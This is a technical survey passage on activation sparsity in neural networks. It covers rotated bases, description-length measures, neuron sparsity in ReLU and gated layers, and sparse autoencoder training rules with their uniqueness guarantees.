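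Most of that advantage comes from changes other than the rotation, though. At 50% sparsity, TEAL had a perplexity of 6.80. Keeping a fixed number of coordinates per token, and tuning how that number varied between parts of a layer, lowered it to 6.02. Adding the rotation lowered it to 5.87. On LLaMA3-8B the rotation helped more, reducing perplexity from 7.71 to 7.22.

Liu and colleagues also tried a single rotation for all the layers of LLaMA3-8B, which gave a perplexity of 7.76, slightly worse than with no rotation. Axes that suit one layer evidently don't suit the others, even though all the layers read from the same stream. LaRoSA therefore needs an extra matrix between layers to convert from one set of axes to the next, which adds 6–7% to the computation.

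### Why the neurons can't be rotated for free

LaRoSA rotates the inputs to attention and to the MLP, but not the MLP's hidden activations, because a gated layer computes those as an entry-by-entry product of two factors. Suppose that, for two neurons, the gate gives (1, 0) and the other factor is (1, 1). Their product is (1, 0), which a 45° rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the factors first gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41), whose product is (0, 1). Building the rotation into the two matrices that produce the factors therefore gives the wrong answer.

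One could still compute the hidden activations normally and then rotate them with a separate matrix. For Gemma 3 4B, this matrix would have 10,240 × 10,240 entries, or about 105 million, while the whole MLP layer has about 79 million weights. A general rotation would therefore require more computation than it was supposed to save.

LaRoSA's 50% sparsity figure for LLaMA2-7B combines counts from two kinds of basis. At this setting, LaRoSA sets 45% of the attention inputs and 40% of the MLP inputs to zero along principal components. It zeroes 57.5% of the hidden activations along neuron axes, and 65% of the entries in the vectors that enter attention's output matrix, which are also unrotated.

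Ning and Rangaraju (2025), in *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance*, set out the general condition. The next layer's weights can absorb a rotation $R^{\top}$ that comes before an activation function $\phi$ only if

$$\phi(R^{\top} z) = R^{\top} \phi(z)$$

ReLU fails this test for most rotations, as the earlier example showed. A *radial* function passes because it only scales the vector by a factor that depends on the vector's length, which rotations preserve.

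Radial functions keep every vector on its own line, so without constant offsets, a hidden layer gains nothing from being wider than its input. Ning and Rangaraju partly overcome this limitation by splitting the space into two subspaces and rescaling each one separately, with rotations allowed only within each subspace. When they tested this design on a small image classifier, rotating to principal axes before removing units raised the share of parameters they could reliably remove without retraining from roughly 30% to 70%. However, even before any pruning, the classifier's accuracy was 4.52% lower than that of the ReLU version.

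The choice of basis also affects how many weights are zero. According to *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026), a suitable choice of hidden axes in a deep network with rotation-invariant activation functions can eliminate close to half of the weights without changing the network's function, apart from rounding error.

### The best axes depend on the purpose

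PCA looks only at the activations. But deleting a coordinate removes its value multiplied by the weights that read it, so a small value with large weights can matter more than a large value with small weights. Song, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *RoShift*, therefore chose rotations using both the activations and the weights. They compared three sets of axes in Llama-3.1-8B, deleting half of the coordinates each time:

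| Axes | Activation variance in the first half of the coordinates | Error in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.5% | 2.11% |
| Principal components | 83.7% | 1.33% |
| Weight-aware | 80.5% | 0.70% |

The error is the squared difference from the full output, divided by the full output's squared size. With Gaussian inputs and random weights, we would expect an error of about 7%, so even the original axes give a much lower error than expected. The weight-aware axes concentrate the activations slightly less than the principal components do, but they nearly halve the error. Which basis is sparsest for practical purposes therefore depends on what we are trying to preserve.

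Across five models and eleven tests, the full method averaged 62.49% accuracy at 50% sparsity, compared with 64.08% for the unmodified models. TEAL averaged 60.89% and LaRoSA 58.73%.

This puts LaRoSA behind TEAL, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues found. The two studies used different tests and allocated sparsity differently, and TEAL also fell slightly short of its sparsity target in the newer study. Another result gives further reason to doubt that PCA rotations help much. When Song and colleagues added an activation-only rotation to plain magnitude selection, accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 52.44% to 53.21% at 50% sparsity but fell from 41.28% to 39.40% at 60%. The rotation's smaller output error doesn't reliably lead to better answers.

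A different change helped much more, and it involves no rotation. The gate values in these models tend to cluster slightly away from zero. Suppose one neuron's gate gives −0.21, −0.20, −0.19 and 1.5 on four tokens. None of these is zero, but subtracting the median, −0.195, leaves −0.015, −0.005, 0.005 and 1.695, and the first three are now easy to drop. RoShift subtracts a median for each neuron and makes up for it at the end of the MLP. Because the medians are constants, the correction is a fixed matrix applied to the MLP's input:

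$$C = W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{diag}(m)\,W_{\text{up}}$$

where $m$ is the list of medians. Adding this step to plain magnitude selection raised accuracy at 50% sparsity from 52.44% to 58.59%. A sparsity figure thus depends on where we put zero as well as on the axes. The correction itself is dense, however, so part of what disappears from the sparse computation returns through $C$.

### L0, dictionary size and error

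An orthonormal basis can't have more axes than the space has dimensions, which limits how sparse a choice of basis can make the activations. A dictionary can have any number of entries. If it has one for every activation vector in the data, every vector becomes 1-sparse with no error. This would work for Gaussian noise too, so we can't learn anything about the network from an L0 of 1 alone. L0 is informative only alongside the size of the dictionary and the reconstruction error.

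Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, put these quantities on a common scale by treating a code as a message. The sender transmits which entries are active and how strongly, and a receiver who has the dictionary rebuilds the vector. If each strength takes $B$ bits, a code with $L_0$ active entries from a dictionary of $D$ costs at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) \text{ bits}$$

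The logarithm is the cost of naming one entry. For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 with 65 active entries out of 25,000, and 7 bits per strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 raw activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376. (The comparison flatters the autoencoder a little, since it recovers only 93% of the variance.)

With a dictionary that has one entry per vector, naming the entry for each of a billion tokens takes only about 30 bits. But the receiver also needs the dictionary, which contains a billion vectors. Spread over the billion tokens, sending it adds 5,376 bits per token, exactly as many as sending the raw activations would take. Sending the dictionary with 25,000 entries adds about 0.13 bits per token.

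Ayonrinde and colleagues use a more extreme version, with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. They report that it requires 13,993 bits per token, but they multiplied two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405.

At a fixed error, reducing L0 usually requires a larger dictionary, and the sparser result isn't necessarily better. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared ones with equal reconstruction error. The sparsest autoencoders' features resembled whole digits from the dataset, while the densest autoencoders' features were point-like or small fragments of digits. Autoencoders in between gave the shortest descriptions, and their features looked like pen strokes that many digits could share.

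A dictionary can have a lower L0 and still need more bits to describe the same properties. Suppose two properties, A and B, are each present on half of all tokens, independently of each other. A dictionary with one entry for each has an average of one active entry per token. Replacing these with three entries, for "A only", "B only" and "both", lowers the average to 0.75, but coding each entry separately then takes about 2.43 bits per token instead of 2. If A and B nearly always occurred together, the third entry would be worth having.

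Researchers differ in what they include in the description length. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) counts the remaining error, the active coefficients and each dictionary entry in use. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) also includes the dictionary, dividing its length among the tokens it is used to encode. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) leaves the dictionary out because the sender and receiver agree on it beforehand.

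The problem predates language models. *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010) distinguishes sparsity as a hypothesis about signals from sparsity as a modelling device. According to the paper, the choice of sparsity and dictionary size becomes critical when sparsity is used as a modelling device.

### What the same L0 costs in two dictionaries

The effect of dictionary size is easy to calculate for Gemma 3 4B. A transcoder with 262,144 features and 64 active ones has the same L0 as an MLP layer cut down to its 64 strongest neurons. By Shabalin and Piotrowski's sign-split count, the second dictionary has 20,480 units. The number of bits needed to say which 64 units are active is the logarithm of the number of possible selections:

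$$\log_2\binom{262{,}144}{64} \approx 856, \qquad \log_2\binom{20{,}480}{64} \approx 620$$

Naming the 64 active transcoder features one by one would take 64 × 18 = 1,152 bits, but their order doesn't matter, which saves 296 bits and leaves 856. That is 236 bits more than it takes to name 64 of the 20,480 neurons, or nearly 4 extra bits per active unit. With 856 bits, one could name about 93 neurons.

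Matching two codes on L0 alone therefore gives the larger dictionary an advantage. The neurons are not necessarily the better description, since the extra bits might allow a smaller error or features that are easier to understand.

A dictionary's L0, size and error don't show whether its features match single concepts, because a code can be sparse and accurate while its features mix several. Mencattini and colleagues showed this with a small autoencoder that had three features, two of them active at a time, trained on data generated from four known concepts. They initialized the features to nearly match single concepts, but during training the features rotated into mixtures, because mixtures gave a smaller error at the same L0. In their theoretical model, this is more likely when concepts often occur together, though the model makes strong simplifying assumptions, such as concepts at right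 angles.

### Does a privileged basis settle the matter?

Neuron sparsity, unlike sparsity in the residual stream or in learned dictionaries, might not depend on a chosen basis, because the nonlinearity singles out the neuron axes.

There is good reason to measure a ReLU layer's sparsity in its neuron basis. The only changes of coordinates compatible with ReLU are reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors, and neither can turn a zero into a nonzero number. Every equivalent version of the layer therefore has the same number of active neurons on a given token.

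The case is weaker for gated layers, where counting active neurons requires a cutoff. In these layers, we can also multiply a neuron's row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by 100 and divide its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by 100 without changing the layer's function. An activation of 0.01 then becomes 1 and may cross the cutoff. Multiplying each activation by the length of its neuron's column of $W_{\text{down}}$ removes this ambiguity. Song and colleagues use a similar score, activation times weight length, to decide which inputs to the attention and gate matrices to keep.

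Once we have settled on a count, the neuron basis is the natural one for describing the layer's computation. That it is also the right basis for describing what the layer represents is a separate claim. Ning and Rangaraju's classifier recognises images even though no axis is special within either of its two subspaces, so if it represents concepts, they don't depend on neuron axes. In ordinary networks, we can learn how often concepts line up with the neuron axes only by experiment. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results for Gemma 3 4B show why the two claims need separate tests. A small set of strongly active neurons accounts for much of the model's behaviour, yet a single neuron's activations, taken over a broad range, can fall into several clusters with different meanings.

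## Few active neurons: how they are counted and why they arise

In a ReLU layer, neuron sparsity for one token is the share of hidden neurons whose activation is exactly zero. A figure for a whole model is usually an average over many tokens. If 92 of a layer's 3,072 neurons are active, the layer is 97% sparse on that token. (Some papers count the other way. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, define activation sparsity as the number of active neurons, so a lower value means a sparser layer.)

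Some current models still produce exact zeros. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that 92.7% of the activations are zero in Nemotron-H-8B, whose neurons square the output of a ReLU. In the more common GELU and SiLU layers, almost no activations are exactly zero, so counting zeros can badly understate how many neurons are nearly off. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) trained a small image classifier with GELU. About 63% of the values entering the nonlinearity were negative, but only 2.6% of the activations were zero. After they replaced GELU with ReLU and trained for one more pass through the data, 70% of the activations were zero and accuracy was practically unchanged.

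### Top-p and critical sparsity

For layers without exact zeros, Szatkowski and colleagues use a cutoff called *top-p*. It keeps the smallest set $K$ of activations whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction $p$ of the total,

$$\sum_{i \in K} |a_i| \;\ge\; p \sum_{i=1}^{n} |a_i|,$$

and sets the others to zero. The sparsity is the share of activations outside $K$.

For the activations (5, −2, 1.5, −1, 0.5) and $p = 0.8$, the absolute values add up to 10, so the kept ones must add up to at least 8. The largest two add up to 7 and the largest three to 8.5, so we keep three and delete two, for a sparsity of 40%. If another token gives (8, 0.8, −0.6, 0.4, 0.2), the first activation is enough by itself and the sparsity is 80%. A rule that always kept the top three would give 40% sparsity for both tokens. On real models, the two rules gave very similar accuracy at the same average sparsity.

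To choose $p$, Szatkowski and colleagues try a range of values and measure the model's accuracy at each. The *critical sparsity* is the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. For a model that normally scores 70%, that means scoring at least 69.3%.

Critical sparsity measures how much deletion a model tolerates, which is not quite the same as how many of its neurons are off. Top-p with $p = 0.8$ removes half the coordinates of Gaussian noise, so a critical sparsity of 50% is much weaker evidence of a sparse code than 50% exact zeros. Critical sparsity also depends on the test. For LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by gradual denoising, it was 83% on questions about everyday physical reasoning and 51% on a test of resolving pronouns.

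### One token or many

Suppose 10% of a layer's neurons are active on each token. Each neuron might fire on a tenth of the tokens, or the same tenth of the neurons might fire on every token while the rest never fire, which makes the layer effectively a narrower one. Sparsity per token is 90% either way, so we also need to know how often each neuron fires to tell these cases apart.

Both patterns can occur in the same model. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons per layer and counted the neurons that fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

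| Layer | Active per token | Active somewhere in the batch |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Last | 3.0% | 95.6% |

Dividing the first column by the second gives the average firing rate of the neurons that fired at all, which is about 31% in the first layer and 3% in the last. Most of the first layer's sparsity comes from neurons that the model has stopped using. Wild and Anderson checked this by permanently switching off the roughly 30% of neurons that were silent in one batch at step 50,000 of a million. The rest of training went just as well, but performance collapsed when they switched off the same number of neurons at random.

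### The lazy neuron study

Much of the recent interest in neuron sparsity goes back to *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023), which measured the share of active neurons in ReLU transformers not trained to be sparse. On average, 3.0% of neurons were active per token in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B16, an image classifier. At the start of training the share was about 50%, as one would expect from random weights, which give positive and negative values about equally often.

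In the first layer of a trained T5-Base, about 93.5% of neurons fired on less than a tenth of 409,600 tokens. Every neuron fired at least occasionally, so dead neurons didn't explain the sparsity.

Li and colleagues found that larger models were sparser. When they varied only the depth of T5, many middle layers of the 32-layer version had under 1% of their neurons active, while no layer of the shallower versions was that sparse. When they varied only the width, wider layers had a smaller share of active neurons but a larger number of them.

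To test whether sparsity reflects structure in the data, they also trained the image classifier with random labels and, separately, with random pixels in place of the images. In both cases every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. A third version used random images with random labels and never repeated an example, so the network could not memorise the training set. Its middle layers were denser, with roughly 10–20% of neurons active, still far below the 50% at the start of training.

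### Gated models

Szatkowski and colleagues measured critical sparsity at several places in the gated layers of three model families. These are their percentages for the pretrained models:

| Model | Hidden activations | Gate, after the nonlinearity | Up-projection | MLP input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.2 | 22.8 | 33.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6 | 28.5 | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.5 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
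| Gemma 3 27B | 74.1 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.4 | 26.5 | 28.8 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.6 | 25.5 | 37.1 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.9 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 46.5 | 17.2 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50.5 | 25.9 | 35.5 | 40.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 71.2 | 39.6 | 43.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.0 | 37.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 71.7 | 48.0 | 52.3 | 47.4 |
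| Qwen 2.5 32B | 65.7 | 40.2 | 52.5 | 54.1 |

The hidden activations tolerate the most deletion in every model. This isn't surprising, because each is the product of a gate value and an up-projection value, and a product is small if either factor is. More surprisingly, the gate tolerates less deletion than the MLP's input in 10 of the 13 models, even though the input hasn't been through this layer's nonlinearity.

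Critical sparsity rises steadily with model size in Gemma and Llama but not in Qwen, where it is higher in the 3B model than in the 7B and higher in the 14B than in the 32B. Szatkowski and colleagues suspect this is partly because Qwen's depth and width grow unevenly with model size. As in the older T5 models, a larger share of inactive neurons doesn't mean fewer active ones. By my arithmetic on Gemma's layer widths, about 3,400 neurons per layer remain active in the 1B model and about 5,600 in the 27B.

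Models of the same size can also differ in sparsity. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B has a critical sparsity of 84.1%, ten percentage points above the pretrained version. *Sparsing Law* (2024) measures tolerated sparsity differently and finds that it hardly depends on scale. More training data made ReLU models sparser but SiLU models less sparse. Whether larger models are sparser may therefore depend on the measure and on how the models were trained.

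### Training for sparsity

Recent work has made neurons much sparser by penalizing their activation during training. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained gated models with a ReLU on the gate and an L1 penalty, a term in the loss proportional to the average absolute activation. Without the penalty, their 1.5-billion-parameter model had 911 of 5,632 neurons active per layer. With a mild penalty, it had fewer than 30, and its average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% for the non-sparse model. Several *Gemma Scope 2* dictionaries aim for about 50 active units, so counts this low are not unique to learned dictionaries.

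The tokens that activated the most neurons in a layer often activated more than ten times as many as the average token. Fragments of web links activated the fewest, while words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many.

Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026), in *Model casting & Low-parameter gating*, start from a model already trained with SiLU. They replace SiLU with a function that is zero for negative inputs and identical to SiLU for positive ones, then continue training. In a model with 0.81 billion parameters, the swap alone made 69% of the gate values zero. Adding an L1 penalty raised this to 89%, with a loss 0.68% higher than that of a SiLU model given the same extra training. (They contrast this with a critical sparsity of at most 40% for an 8B model, but that figure is for deleting MLP inputs and hidden activations together. For hidden activations alone, Llama 3.1 8B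 reaches 51.9%.)

### Why most neurons stay inactive

Li and colleagues' random-data experiments point to the training process, and they proved a result about its first step. Suppose a layer's output is $f = \sum_j h_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the write direction of neuron $j$, and the loss is half the squared distance from $f$ to a target $y$. For an active neuron $i$,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i} = h_i \|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \ne i} h_j \langle v_i, v_j\rangle - \langle v_i, y\rangle$$

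Before training, the write directions are random, independent and zero on average. The last two terms therefore average to zero and the first is positive, so gradient descent lowers the activation on average. Intuitively, an untrained neuron contributes only noise, and reducing that noise lowers the loss. The same holds for the cross-entropy loss that language models use. The proof covers only the start of training, because after one update the write directions depend on the targets.

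Shvetsov and colleagues extend the result to earlier layers and propose a feedback loop. If a neuron's inputs are mostly positive, lowering its activation during training makes its weights more negative, which lowers its activation on other inputs too. In their experiments, weights became more negative even when the network trained on random numbers, except in the first layer, whose inputs had not passed through a nonlinearity. In an image classifier whose normalisation subtracts the mean, about 44% of values were negative before the nonlinearity, compared with 60–80% in most of the other networks.

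It is less clear how the loop works in a language model, where the neurons read the residual stream. The stream has both positive and negative entries, so making every weight more negative would not reliably turn neurons off.

Regularization, meaning any pressure towards simpler or smaller solutions, may also explain why few neurons are active. Cetin and colleagues' L1 results show that explicit penalties increase sparsity, and *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that weight decay affects how the share of inactive neurons changes over time in a small network. Ordinary training has no L1 penalty, however, so Peng and colleagues look for an implicit pressure. Stochastic gradient descent tends to favour flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

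Their link between flatness and sparsity starts from a simple fact about ReLU. An inactive neuron's read direction gets no gradient, so for one token with input $x$,

$$\|\nabla_{W_{\text{in}}} \ell\|^2 = \|x\|^2 \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i}\right)^2$$

The left side, averaged over the training data, equals a measure of the loss's curvature. The number of active neurons is therefore this measure divided by the average contribution of an active neuron. If the curvature stays low while the contributions grow, fewer neurons can be active.

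The equation is an identity, so it would hold whatever caused the sparsity. The measurements don't clearly support flatness as the cause either. In Peng and colleagues' image models, curvature rose during training, and the number of active neurons fell only because the denominator rose faster.

In another experiment, they designed nonlinearities with a flat part at a nonzero value, so that a neuron could have a zero derivative and a nonzero activation. In most layers of the trained image models, at least 70% of derivatives were zero and at least 70% of activations were nonzero. Training seems to push neurons onto the flat part of the nonlinearity, which happens to be at zero for ReLU.

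In a 124-million-parameter language model, Shvetsov and colleagues found that about 89% of the values entering the nonlinearity were negative with either ReLU or GELU. Training produced the negative values in both models, but only the ReLU architecture turned them into exact zeros. Lomeli and colleagues likewise found that adding an L1 penalty without changing the nonlinearity produced little sparsity and made the model worse.

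### What can be inferred from a low count

Li and colleagues' image classifier had 6.3% of its neurons active when it learned from real images and labels. When the labels or images were random, the share was still under 10% in every layer. A low count therefore doesn't show that the data contained anything meaningful to learn, and it is poor evidence that neurons stand for concepts.

It isn't evidence against it either. A network trained on random labels may still learn features that help it memorise particular images. The data also affected which layers were sparsest. With random images, the first four layers became sparser and the last few denser.

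Sparse activations can save computation whatever the neurons mean. In a gated layer, the savings are smaller than the sparsity figure suggests, because the program must first compute the whole gate to find the zeros. If a share $s$ of the gate values is zero, the layer does the work of $3 - 2s$ matrix multiplications instead of 3, which makes it at most 2.5 times faster at 90% sparsity. Lomeli and colleagues measured a speedup of 2.06 times on a GPU.

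Firing rates also affect how many neurons a program must load when it processes many tokens at once, because it must load every neuron that is active for any of them. In the last layer of Wild and Anderson's model, that would be 3% of the neurons for one token but nearly all for a batch of 8,192.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested whether sparse neurons are easier to interpret. They trained a small language model that allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active on a token. Another language model described each of 100 neurons from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a model of the same width without the limit and 50% for guessing. Forcing neurons to be sparse made them easier to describe in this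 case, though the model had only five layers and was trained on simple children's stories.

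## Few active dictionary features: how a sparse autoencoder imposes them

Korznikov and colleagues trained a language model to work with at most 8 active neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) places a similar limit on the number of active dictionary features used to describe a model that has already been trained.

### Encoding and decoding a vector

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a code $f$ with one entry per dictionary feature, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

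$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

This is the version in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. It works in four steps:

1. Subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$, a learned offset that the decoder adds back at the end.
2. For each feature, take the dot product with its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and add its bias. The result is the feature's *pre-activation*.
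3. Replace negative pre-activations with zero. The features that remain positive are the active ones.
4. Multiply each active feature's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ by its activation, and add up the results.

These are the equations of a ReLU MLP layer, apart from the first offset. The SAE is much wider, and its target output is its own input.

To train it, researchers run text through the language model, record the activation vectors (8 billion of them in Anthropic's case) and use gradient descent to reduce

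$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty with a weight $\lambda$ that the trainer chooses. Penalizing L0 would be more direct, but gradient descent can't use a count that stays the same when an entry changes slightly.

People who train SAEs also fix the norm of each decoder column at one. Otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features.

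### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The L1 penalty sets weak activations to zero, but it also shrinks the rest. Suppose a vector contains a single feature with strength $a$. The best activation $f$ minimizes $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a feature of strength 0.2 gets an activation of zero, as intended, but a feature of strength 2 gets 1.75.

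*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) addresses this side effect, known as shrinkage, by splitting the encoder into two parts. One part determines which features are active, and the penalty applies only to this part. The other estimates how strong they are. In typical settings, these SAEs needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. Shi and colleagues note that most of the improvement came from better feature directions and only a small part from removing shrinkage.

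*TopK* drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token. *BatchTopK* keeps the largest across a whole batch of tokens, so tokens have $k$ active features on average, but some have more than others.

*JumpReLU* gives each feature its own learned threshold. A pre-activation above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything else becomes zero. Lowering the bias of an ordinary ReLU would also remove weak activations, but it would subtract the same amount from the strong ones. The loss penalizes L0 directly, and training uses an approximate gradient because the jump has no useful gradient.

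Suppose five features have pre-activations of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5 on one token, and 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −1.0 on another.

| Rule | Active on first token | Active on second token | How the trainer controls L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 4 | 3 | Indirectly, through $\lambda$ |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 2 | 2 | Directly, for every token |
| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 3 | 1 | Directly, on average |
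| JumpReLU, thresholds of 0.5 | 2 | 1 | Through the weight of the L0 penalty |

None of these rules guarantees that every feature gets used. A low count per token can hide features that never fire, like the silent neurons in Wild and Anderson's model. In very wide TopK dictionaries, up to 90% of features can die during training. Shi and colleagues report that a better initialization and an extra loss that trains dead features on the remaining error reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

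### Who chooses L0

Under all of these rules, the trainer chooses L0. TopK lets the trainer set it directly, while a penalty requires some trial and error. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, for example, trained families of SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ and plotted how L0 traded off against accuracy.

Neuron sparsity, unlike dictionary sparsity, can arise without being imposed. Li and colleagues measured that T5-Base keeps 3% of its neurons active, although it wasn't trained to do so. The models that Cetin and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty on neurons are an intermediate case, because the researchers also chose the penalty, but the models compute with the few neurons that remain active.

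We therefore can't conclude from an SAE with an L0 of 50 that the layer represents about fifty things per token. We can measure how small the reconstruction error is at a given L0 and dictionary size.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) trained an SAE with 16,896 features on 768-dimensional vectors from GPT-2's residual stream. With about 36 active features, it left a normalised squared error of 6.1%. Counting the possible selections of 36 features shows that if the vectors had been Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction, no dictionary of this size could have got the error much below 40%. So GPT-2's activations are far easier to describe with a few features than this kind of noise. But real activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, and that alone makes them easier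 to approximate. A fairer test would use noise with the same variances and correlations as the activations, which would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

The error also depends on the training method. Gated SAEs roughly halved the L0 needed for comparable accuracy on the same language model. A measured error is therefore an upper bound on the lowest error achievable with a dictionary of the same size and L0.

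The choice of L0 also affects which features the SAE learns. Shi and colleagues report that too low an L0 encourages features that mix correlated concepts, while too high an L0 allows other kinds of mixture. In tests on artificial data with known features, the L0 that gave the most accurate directions differed from the one that gave the most accurate firing patterns, so there may be no single correct setting.

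### Sparse coding

Barez and colleagues trace SAEs back to decades of work on sparse coding, including a 1996 paper by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. Olshausen and Field looked for a dictionary that could represent each small patch of a natural image with only a few active entries. The entries they learned resembled the patterns of light that certain cells in the visual cortex respond to.

Sparse coding minimizes essentially the same loss as an SAE with an L1 penalty, but it has no encoder to compute the codes. Instead, it holds the dictionary fixed and solves a separate optimization problem to find each input's code, then holds the codes fixed and improves the dictionary, alternating between these two steps.

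An SAE replaces the first step with an encoder that computes the code in a single pass. Statisticians call this *amortized inference*, because training one encoder replaces solving a new problem for each input. This makes it practical to encode billions of vectors, though the encoder may not find the best code.

### When a sparse code is unique

A vector has infinitely many codes in an overcomplete dictionary. Results from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, show that there is often a single best one.

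Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between two different dictionary directions, measured as the absolute value of their cosine similarity. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved that a code that reproduces a vector exactly and has fewer than

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

active entries is the only code that sparse. Every other exact code needs more.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) give a short proof in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*. Suppose two different codes produce the same vector. Then their difference produces zero, so it is a combination of dictionary directions that cancel. Let $s$ be the smallest number of directions that can cancel. The difference has at least $s$ nonzero entries, so the two codes have at least $s$ between them and can't both have fewer than $s/2$. Directions that overlap very little can cancel only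 in large groups, and $s$ is at least $1 + 1/\mu$.

Any two of the three arrows at 120° have an overlap of 0.5, so the bound is 1.5 and only codes with one active entry are certain to be unique. Two active entries are already too many, because the point $2d_1 + d_2$ has the code (2, 1, 0), but also (1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, −2). An SAE's codes have no negative entries, so only the first of these three is possible.

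For real dictionaries, the guarantee is weaker than one might hope. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can't make all the overlaps arbitrarily small. For $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions,

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}$$

With 16,384 directions in the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, $\mu$ is at least 0.018. Even for the best possible dictionary of this size, the theorem therefore covers codes with at most 28 active entries, while several dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* have a target of about 50. The limit can be far lower in a learned dictionary, because $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9, the theorem covers only codes with a single active entry.

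Denser codes may still be unique. If the 16,384 directions were random, at least 2,561 of them would be needed to cancel, so codes with up to 1,280 active entries would be unique. Practical methods can also recover many of these codes. In the simulations in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), recovery required about $2k\ln(m/k)$ dimensions for $k$ active entries, or about 580 for $k = 50$. However, learned directions aren't random, and these uniqueness results apply to exact codes, whereas an SAE only approximates its input. The results also take the dictionary as given, so they don't show whether the network uses the same one.

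### What a single pass can miss

Even if a unique sparse code exists, an SAE's encoder may not find it. If the encoder's rows are the arrows themselves, the earlier point $2d_1 + d_2$, at (−0.87, 1.5), gives dot products of 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the code is (1.5, 0, 0). The second feature is missing from the code because, although it contributes 1 to its own dot product, the first feature contributes −1, since the two arrows point partly in opposite directions.

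Orthogonal matching pursuit is a standard method for finding sparse codes. In each round, it picks the direction that best matches what is still unexplained, then recalculates the strengths of all the directions picked so far. If we allow only positive strengths, it starts with $d_1$ at a strength of 1.5. That leaves (−0.87, 0), which has a dot product of 0.75 with $d_2$. Adding $d_2$ and recalculating gives the correct code, (2, 1, 0). Bruckstein and colleagues prove that orthogonal matching pursuit and minimizing L1 among exact codes both always find the sparsest code when that code is within the bound above. In general, finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

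Changing the encoder's weights wouldn't solve the problem. For a point $(x, y)$, the correct activation of the first feature is $y + 0.58\,|x|$, or zero if that is negative. For a fixed $y$, this grows as $x$ moves away from zero in either direction, but a single ReLU applied to a weighted sum can grow in only one direction.

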